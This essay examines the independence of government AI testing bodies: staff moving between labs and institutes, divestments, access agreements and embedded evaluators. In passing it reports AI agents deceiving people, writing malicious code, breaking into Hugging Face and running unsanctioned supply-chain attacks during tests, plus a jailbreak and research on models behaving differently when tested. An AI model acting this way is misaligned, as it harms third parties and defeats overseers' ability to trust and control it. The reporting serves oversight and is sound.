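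Its examples vary in strength. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, founded an institute in Montreal that had accepted about $10 million from Google since 2016. The money gave him no personal stake in Google's profits, but the head of an institute may hesitate to offend a donor. David Krueger had received about $2.3 million from funders connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has spent heavily on preventing AI catastrophe. These funders might influence his opinions, but they do not sell AI models.

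Paul Christiano is the hardest case to dismiss. He ran a team at OpenAI until 2021, and the group could not establish whether he still had a financial interest in the company. He also co-founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that the government had named as one of the taskforce's technical partners. An adviser whose own organization works with the body he advises has an ordinary conflict of interest, whatever he believes about the risk of an AI catastrophe. The group also fairly asked why the government had announced that it would manage the chair's interests but had not mentioned those of the other members.

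The broader charge about the agenda is hard to test with staff records. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe might work on it at OpenAI and then at the institute for that reason, so a shared outlook doesn't prove that it came from the company. The Citizens gave no example of a decision that any of the four had changed in a company's favor.

### What Ian Hogarth sold

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's register lists four of Hogarth's investments that fell directly within the taskforce's work: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, as well as his investment in Faculty, a British AI company that was not within the taskforce's work. He appears to have kept his stake in Stability AI, which makes image generators, under an arrangement that stops him from gaining anything from it. The register gives no reason for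 this, but shares in private companies are often hard to sell.

The price for his shares was their value in June 2023. If a stake was worth $100,000 that month and $150,000 when he completed the sale six months later, he would receive $100,000 and the buyer would gain the other $50,000. From his first day in office, he could not profit from a rise in Anthropic's value, even if his own work had caused it. Moncef Slaoui's pledge on his GSK shares was looser, since it let him keep any gain that matched the drug industry's.

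The cost to Hogarth of selling his Anthropic stake depends on its size, which the register does not give. The New York Times put Anthropic's value at about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and a possible $900 billion by May 2026. If a $100,000 stake had grown at the same rate, it would have become $22.5 million. The true figure would be lower, because the new shares a company issues to raise money reduce the portion each existing shareholder owns. If that had halved his portion, he would have missed out on about $11 million. Hogarth, who has a mortgage, told the newspaper that selling "wasn't a trivial decision at all" and called it "expensive".

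The same arithmetic shows why the sale was necessary. If he still owned $11 million in Anthropic shares, a 2 percent fall after a damaging test result would cost him more than the institute's maximum annual salary. Recusal would not have worked, because the chair would have had to stay out of every discussion of one of the three or four most important labs.

Hogarth agreed to recuse himself from smaller matters, such as purchasing decisions. He remains a partner at Plural, a venture capital firm, but takes no part in its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within the institute's work. If a Plural fund holds a stake in such a company, he can apparently still benefit as a minority, passive investor. He also promised not to pass on confidential information. That promise is the hardest to enforce, because an investor who has seen what the newest models can do may make better investments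 in companies far outside the institute's work without disclosing anything.

The department also judged several of Hogarth's other investments, and several of his wife's, to be outside the institute's work. The register does not name these investments, so readers have to trust the department's judgment.

### Turnover at the top of the American center

Christiano became head of AI safety at the American institute in April 2024. The month before, journalists had reported that some staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency that houses the institute, were threatening to resign over his expected appointment. They objected less to his years at OpenAI than to his ties to effective altruism, which they feared would compromise the agency's objectivity. Companies use NIST's measurements because they consider the agency neutral, so its staff had a professional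 reason to worry about any strong commitment, commercial or not.

The second Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run it, then dropped him almost immediately. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell 2026) reports that the department chose someone else while Burns was still "in the onboarding process". The Daily Signal, the conservative outlet that published the story, first reported that Burns would leave the center, then issued a correction. The Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, reported that the director "was hired and then fired within days".

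The accounts may describe the same events, since someone can accept a job, begin the paperwork and lose the post before doing any work. The reason for the reversal matters more, but the department said only that it wanted to go in another direction. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. It had refused the military unrestricted use of its technology, and the defense secretary had declared the company a supply chain risk. If Burns lost the job because of this dispute, his background at the lab hurt him, which is the opposite of what one would expect from regulatory capture by his old employer. His removal might still have pleased Anthropic's competitors.

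The new director, Chris Fall, had no background in the AI labs. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and served as acting chief scientist of the Office of Naval Research, according to Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*. He resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University (NIST, 2026), also became acting head.

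The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by 8 November. By then the center had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and several staff had left. The administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cited The Information. Six months earlier, around the time Burns lost the post, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited two White House officials to help manage the center.

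Keeping lab alumni out of the top post has therefore not made the center independent. It has lost continuity, and the White House has gained influence over it. With $10 million a year, the center could pay about 50 people the British institute's top salary if it spent nothing on computers. OpenAI, whose models the center tests, has publicly asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. OpenAI may want a competent tester, or it may prefer a friendly federal center to state laws.

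### The European rules

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models and can seek fines. The EU's staff regulations largely cover the technical specialists it hires on temporary contracts. Recruits must declare personal interests before they start, and officials may not hold interests in companies under the Commission's authority that could impair their independence. For two years after leaving, former staff must tell the Commission about new jobs, and it can forbid any that conflict with its interests. On paper, these rules are stricter than Hogarth's agreement, which covers only him and sets no terms for his next job. But declarations alone did not settle the vaccine dispute, because outsiders could not check them.

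### From government to the labs

Matt Clifford had advised two prime ministers and helped build the taskforce that became the institute. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on risky science, much of it involving AI. Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that he planned to join Anthropic, according to a letter from the science minister (McDonald, 2026). In August they agreed terms under which he could do both jobs. He would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and ARIA would keep useful information from reaching the company. The department's most senior official approved the arrangement.

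On 2 September, Anthropic announced that Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, would manage its relations with governments outside North America. Two days later Dame Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, called the overlap between the two roles "a clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). ARIA also held a commercial license with Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Anthropic replied that Clifford had no part in those dealings, which ARIA's executives handled behind an "ethical wall" with outside lawyers. Clifford resigned as chair on 6 September, saying he did not want his new job to become a distraction. The Guardian reported that MPs had forced him out.

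The problem was the breadth of Clifford's two jobs, though nobody has accused him of doing anything improper. Recusal works when an official can identify the few decisions that concern his company, but an agency that funds AI research makes many decisions that affect the whole industry. His work for Anthropic was to win the confidence of governments, and chairing a British public body could help him do that even if he never handled a matter involving Anthropic.

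Clifford said that the secretary of state had asked him to stay until 6 November during the search for a successor, according to The Next Web. McDonald agreed, under new conditions. Clifford had to recuse himself from any decision on the wider AI sector that might disproportionately benefit Anthropic. ARIA could not agree any partnership with the company in that period, and he could not use his position to support its fundraising or public profile. ARIA also had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards. The government imposed tighter rules for these two months than it had thought necessary for an arrangement with no end date, although the conflict was no greater in September than in August, when the public did not yet know about it.

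Onwurah had also asked whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to solve. In his reply of 18 September, McDonald set no such limit, but said he had asked officials to review how the department handles conflicts. Onwurah's committee has pursued the case by letter, and the AI minister was to reply separately about AI safety.

Of these AI cases, Clifford's most resembles that of a dollar-a-year man, because a company paid him while he held a public post. But the company recruited a serving official, whereas in 1942 companies lent their executives to the government. According to Dnews' Greek news article *Περιστρεφόμενες θύρες*, he defended the job by arguing that companies and governments would have to make the most important decisions about AI together. Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, objected that taking inside knowledge of such a sensitive policy to a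 company so soon gives it a huge advantage. Brake's objection concerns what Clifford learned in Downing Street, which he had left only about a year before, so his resignation from ARIA does not answer it.

Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the British institute, now has advisory roles at Anthropic and Microsoft. He told The New York Times that AI companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". George Osborne, a former chancellor, joined OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic.

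Others took roles outside the labs. Irving is starting a nonprofit research organization in California and will remain an adviser to the institute. Leung became the institute's vice-chair in the autumn of 2026 and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Declercq joined the research organization RAND (RAND, *Antony Declercq*). These few careers can't show how often staff move to a lab, because reporters cover prominent people but usually not a junior engineer who joins OpenAI.

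### Why it matters that they are alumni

Most of the lab veterans known to have joined the institutes had left their companies first. Unlike secondees, they are not paid by a lab and have no job held open there, so they can publish awkward findings without later having to explain them to a manager at the lab. Irving also changed his mind about his old employer's view of the subject, having had two years to reconsider it.

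This independence makes it harder for the state to recruit. Lab alumni have to bear the pay cut themselves, so the institutes rely on people with strong convictions about AI risk, savings from an earlier lab job, or both. The Citizens complained about the convictions, but the government would probably have to pay more to hire specialists with weaker ones.

A former lab employee may also have more at stake financially than a secondee. He keeps his vested shares when he resigns, and after a few years at a lab he could own a stake that rises in value as quickly as Hogarth's former stake did. Civil servants normally declare such interests to their department, not to the public. Officials may have questioned Christiano and Irving thoroughly about their interests, but outsiders would have no way of knowing.

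Future employment is harder to regulate than shareholdings. The American patent examiners who favored their future employers hoped to be hired but had no agreement with them. An institute researcher who wants to return to industry has perhaps five or six likely employers, and they are the companies whose models she tests. She could impress them by breaking their safeguards, as Che's model predicts. Davies's team does this as its job, then helps the companies fix what it finds. But a researcher might also learn which kinds of criticism the labs welcome. They are usually much happier to hear about a flaw they can fix within a week than to hear that they should delay a release.

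## Test reports and access agreements: what the AI institutes need from the labs

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without first sending it to the British institute. The institute would have had nothing to test even if all its researchers had come from universities and the intelligence agencies and none had owned AI shares or wanted a job at a lab. A law entitling the institute to the model would have helped, even with a staff hired entirely from OpenAI.

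### What a lab can refuse

Neither the British institute nor the American center can compel a lab to hand anything over, and both rely on voluntary agreements. The British institute receives advanced models from the major labs under these agreements, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents caught in new breaches when tested*. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* listed voluntary agreements among the American center's tasks when Lutnick renamed it in 2025.

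Both institutes need access to models before the public gets them. OpenAI said that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints (copies saved during development) as well as the final release candidates, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). But a company can change a model after the test. In April 2026, after six hours of expert work, the British institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a method that reliably gets a model to answer requests it should refuse. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. The institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complained. It is unclear whether OpenAI withheld something or ran out of time before the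 launch, but it was free to release the model either way.

Testing the final version may also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do damage while its developer is still using it internally. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The risk also depends partly on how well a lab monitors its own systems, which a tester who receives only the model cannot see. Apollo had an interest in this argument because it wanted to work inside the labs, but the Hugging Face attack supports it.

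Testers also need versions with the safeguards switched off. If an ordinary chatbot declines to help with a cyberattack, the tester learns that the filter works but not what the model could do if someone got past it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that private assessors normally receive models intended for the public and get deeper access when an evaluation requires it, which OpenAI decides. These terms are only a rough guide to OpenAI's agreements with governments, but it has let the British institute test models with their hacking filters disabled.

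The labs share least about how they train their models. The British institute lacks this information, which limits its project on whether models recognize a test and behave differently during it. METR, a private nonprofit testing group, has seen a little more. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic let the group read five passages left out of the company's public risk report and answered more than two dozen of the group's questions, though it could have declined to do either.

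Computing power determines how much a tester can check independently. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify, it retrained them to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few organizations outside the labs have the equipment for that, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods rather than repeat the experiment themselves. It made changes in response to their feedback.

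The British institute has published a tool that ends a test once further runs would add little, which suggests that its computing budget is also tight. Doing fewer runs is risky when bad behavior is rare. In one cybersecurity exercise that the institute ran 122 times, agents took forbidden actions in 10 runs, or about 8 percent. If every run carried that same risk, a tester who did only 12 runs would have a 36 percent chance (0.918 to the twelfth power) of seeing no forbidden actions.

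Finally, the institutes need early warning of trouble inside the labs. In October 2026 the American center and two security agencies asked developers to report incidents in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions, including near misses. This reporting is voluntary, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had finalized a voluntary framework for testing models in August but had not released it by 10 September. Until it did, outsiders could not check what the labs had promised.

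### What the British institute has published

The British institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, according to The New York Times. A Times reporter watched four of the institute's experts send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe for anthrax. The work is useful but is weaker evidence of the institute's independence than it appears, because if every model fails, no company looks worse than its competitors.

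Some findings may even help a company. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. Six days later, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model a step up from earlier ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI mocked Anthropic's warnings, saying it was "clearly incredible marketing to say, 'We have built a bomb.'" He is a competitor, but he was right that a dangerous product can sound impressive.

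The AI Security Institute's incident report of August 2026 is much better evidence, because companies have little reason to publicize that their agents deceive strangers. The institute disclosed that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations during the 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a person to approve it. The institute found no resulting harm. It did not name the company behind the worst case, but Anthropic confirmed that the agent was its own.

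Anthropic objected that the prompts set no specific limits on internet use and that the institute had tested versions without the normal safeguards, according to Financial Express' *How Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deceived cybersecurity tests*. The objection is fair, and the institute itself had named the vague instructions as a possible cause. The report also embarrassed the institute, because its standard procedures had given the agents internet access. On 1 October the institute described the changes it had made to its test security and the work that remained.

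The AI Security Institute also kept publishing findings that companies would not welcome. On 28 September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. In a supply-chain attack, the intruder tampers with software that the target will later install.

Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute a month after the August report. According to the institute, no other foreign body had received the model either, so a general restriction on foreign access is a more likely explanation than punishment for the report. Still, an institute that has lost access once, for whatever reason, may think about that when drafting its next report.

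The main weakness in the case for the institute's independence is that it shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Some secrecy is right, since nobody should publish the prompts that produced the anthrax recipe. But if the institute completed 40 evaluations and published 10 (numbers invented for illustration), outsiders could not tell from harsh language in the 10 why it had withheld the other 30. A yearly count of the tests it completed and withheld, with the reason for each omission, would help outsiders judge its independence without revealing anything useful to terrorists.

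The published reports also do not show how much the labs change in response. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits work by the British and American bodies with concrete security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic, which the companies described on their own blogs.

### The American center stops publishing

Lutnick told the American center to test the industry's models and to serve as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, two jobs that do not fit together easily. He also told it to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Under those instructions, even career civil servants with no shares in the companies and no friends at the labs could favor the industry.

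The reported pressure on the center's publications, however, came from the government. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration was reining in the center, which had led unclassified evaluations until then.

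Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June about reports that the center had orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He asked them to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported a larger role for the NSA but thought public findings helped American developers and researchers. The published work he cited was on DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Exposing flaws in a Chinese competitor's models does not harm American labs, so those reports would have been weak evidence of the center's independence even if it had kept publishing them.

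Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The Associated Press reported in November that the center was still not publishing its research. The halt is only partial, because the center helped write the October guidance on incidents.

No lab asks for the silence in any of these accounts, and OpenAI had publicly asked for more support for the center. Classifying some results also makes sense, because a detailed description of what a model can break into would help attackers. But secrecy spares the labs embarrassment, and a government that wants its companies to beat China's may suppress a damaging finding without being lobbied.

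Supporters of the center's informal reporting to the White House argue that it could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. According to Reuters, a White House official told The Information that the plan to move three of the center's officials resulted from coordination problems with the Commerce Department. These are serious arguments for a body with $10 million a year and no permanent head, but access to the president helps a testing agency only if it can still report results he does not want to hear.

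The British institute, where lab alumni lead much of the technical work, kept publishing in 2026, while the American center stopped publishing under leaders who had not come from the labs. Two cases are too few to show that lab alumni make an institute more willing to publish, and the governments differ in many other ways.

### Influence without a recruit

For the paper *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts in 2024 about how companies influence American policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (steering which problems officials discuss), 13 mentioned advocacy, nine mentioned information management (controlling what officials and the public find out), and seven mentioned cultural capture through status. Most of these channels do not require anyone to change jobs. The counts don't measure how often companies succeeded, and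 the interviews predate most of the events described here.

Newer evidence includes more than opinions. The AI Accountability Lab collected 249 cases of attempted influence. Anthropic spent $1.56 million on American lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1 million, according to Transformer. Information management is harder to count than lobbying because it is usually hidden in contracts.

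OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing extracts from its contracts with private assessors. Assessors must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing research, and the contracts treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. An assessor who gets an alarming answer from such a model therefore needs permission to quote it. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and that it never makes payment depend on the results. Several assessors have published reports under these rules, but readers still cannot tell whether an assessor left out a finding because it expected OpenAI to object.

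### Outside evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. This would reverse the dollar-a-year arrangement, because the evaluators would go into the firm and bring back knowledge of it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun work. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarized a TechCrunch report, the team's six researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly like that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic gave up the right to block their publications and can ask them to remove only certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally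 privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can disclose what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. Only METR has these terms. A middle group of evaluators gets less information but can also publish freely, while those doing narrow reviews, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need permission to publish.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. The arrangement is weaker than that, because the lab can end it, whereas a bank cannot remove its inspectors.

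OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for Apollo Research, which will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal only because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what an employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. When OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, praises the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of what Altman pledged.

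These terms followed a dispute over who would control the reports. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks who said that in early October both companies were seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text. The labs have reason to worry, since an evaluator who works at one company this year could take its secrets to another next year.

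METR's earlier work on the Hugging Face attack shows how dependence can affect honest people even when no shares or job offers are involved. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They then edited the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said they had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from nonpublic information that OpenAI redacted. They also admitted that worry about deterring labs from inviting evaluators in after future incidents had influenced their drafting.

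Evaluators can also have a financial conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly and with which it already ran a joint business group. An open letter from a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties, and Anthropic also holds that evaluators should not depend on it financially. Accenture could survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the staff who manage the account might still want to keep it.

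Evaluators embedded in the labs could help governments or give them an excuse to do less testing themselves. METR's public reports may give the institutes information about training that no lab has given them directly. But Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked the Associated Press what role was left for government testing if labs arrange their own. Early on, METR denied in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had claimed to have audited any lab or to provide meaningful oversight, and said that how much it could do depended partly on whether companies wanted to give it access.

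### What the EU can demand

The EU has made some of this access compulsory. Under its AI Act, the European Commission gained enforcement powers over developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations does so.

| What a tester needs | What the AI Act provides |
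|---|---|
| The model | Access on demand for an evaluation, including source code |
| A version without safeguards | No explicit right, though the general power of access may cover it |
| Information on training | Documentation of the training process, data and computing used, on request |
| Early warning | Notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold, and reports of serious incidents |

In the European Union, a developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the fine could reach $600 million. In Britain or the United States, a lab that ended its voluntary agreement would face only bad publicity.

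The Commission can evaluate a model only to judge compliance when the documents it has received are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. It has no routine right to test every model before launch. The Act applies to models placed on the European market, so a lab may be able to avoid it by keeping a model for internal use or releasing it only elsewhere. Officials must protect trade secrets, and the Act does not require them to publish their test results. After a few months of enforcement, it is too early to know how the Commission will use these powers or how the labs will respond.

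A law also cannot supply people who know what to look for in the source code. The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations for it, but many of the best qualified will have learned the work at a frontier lab.
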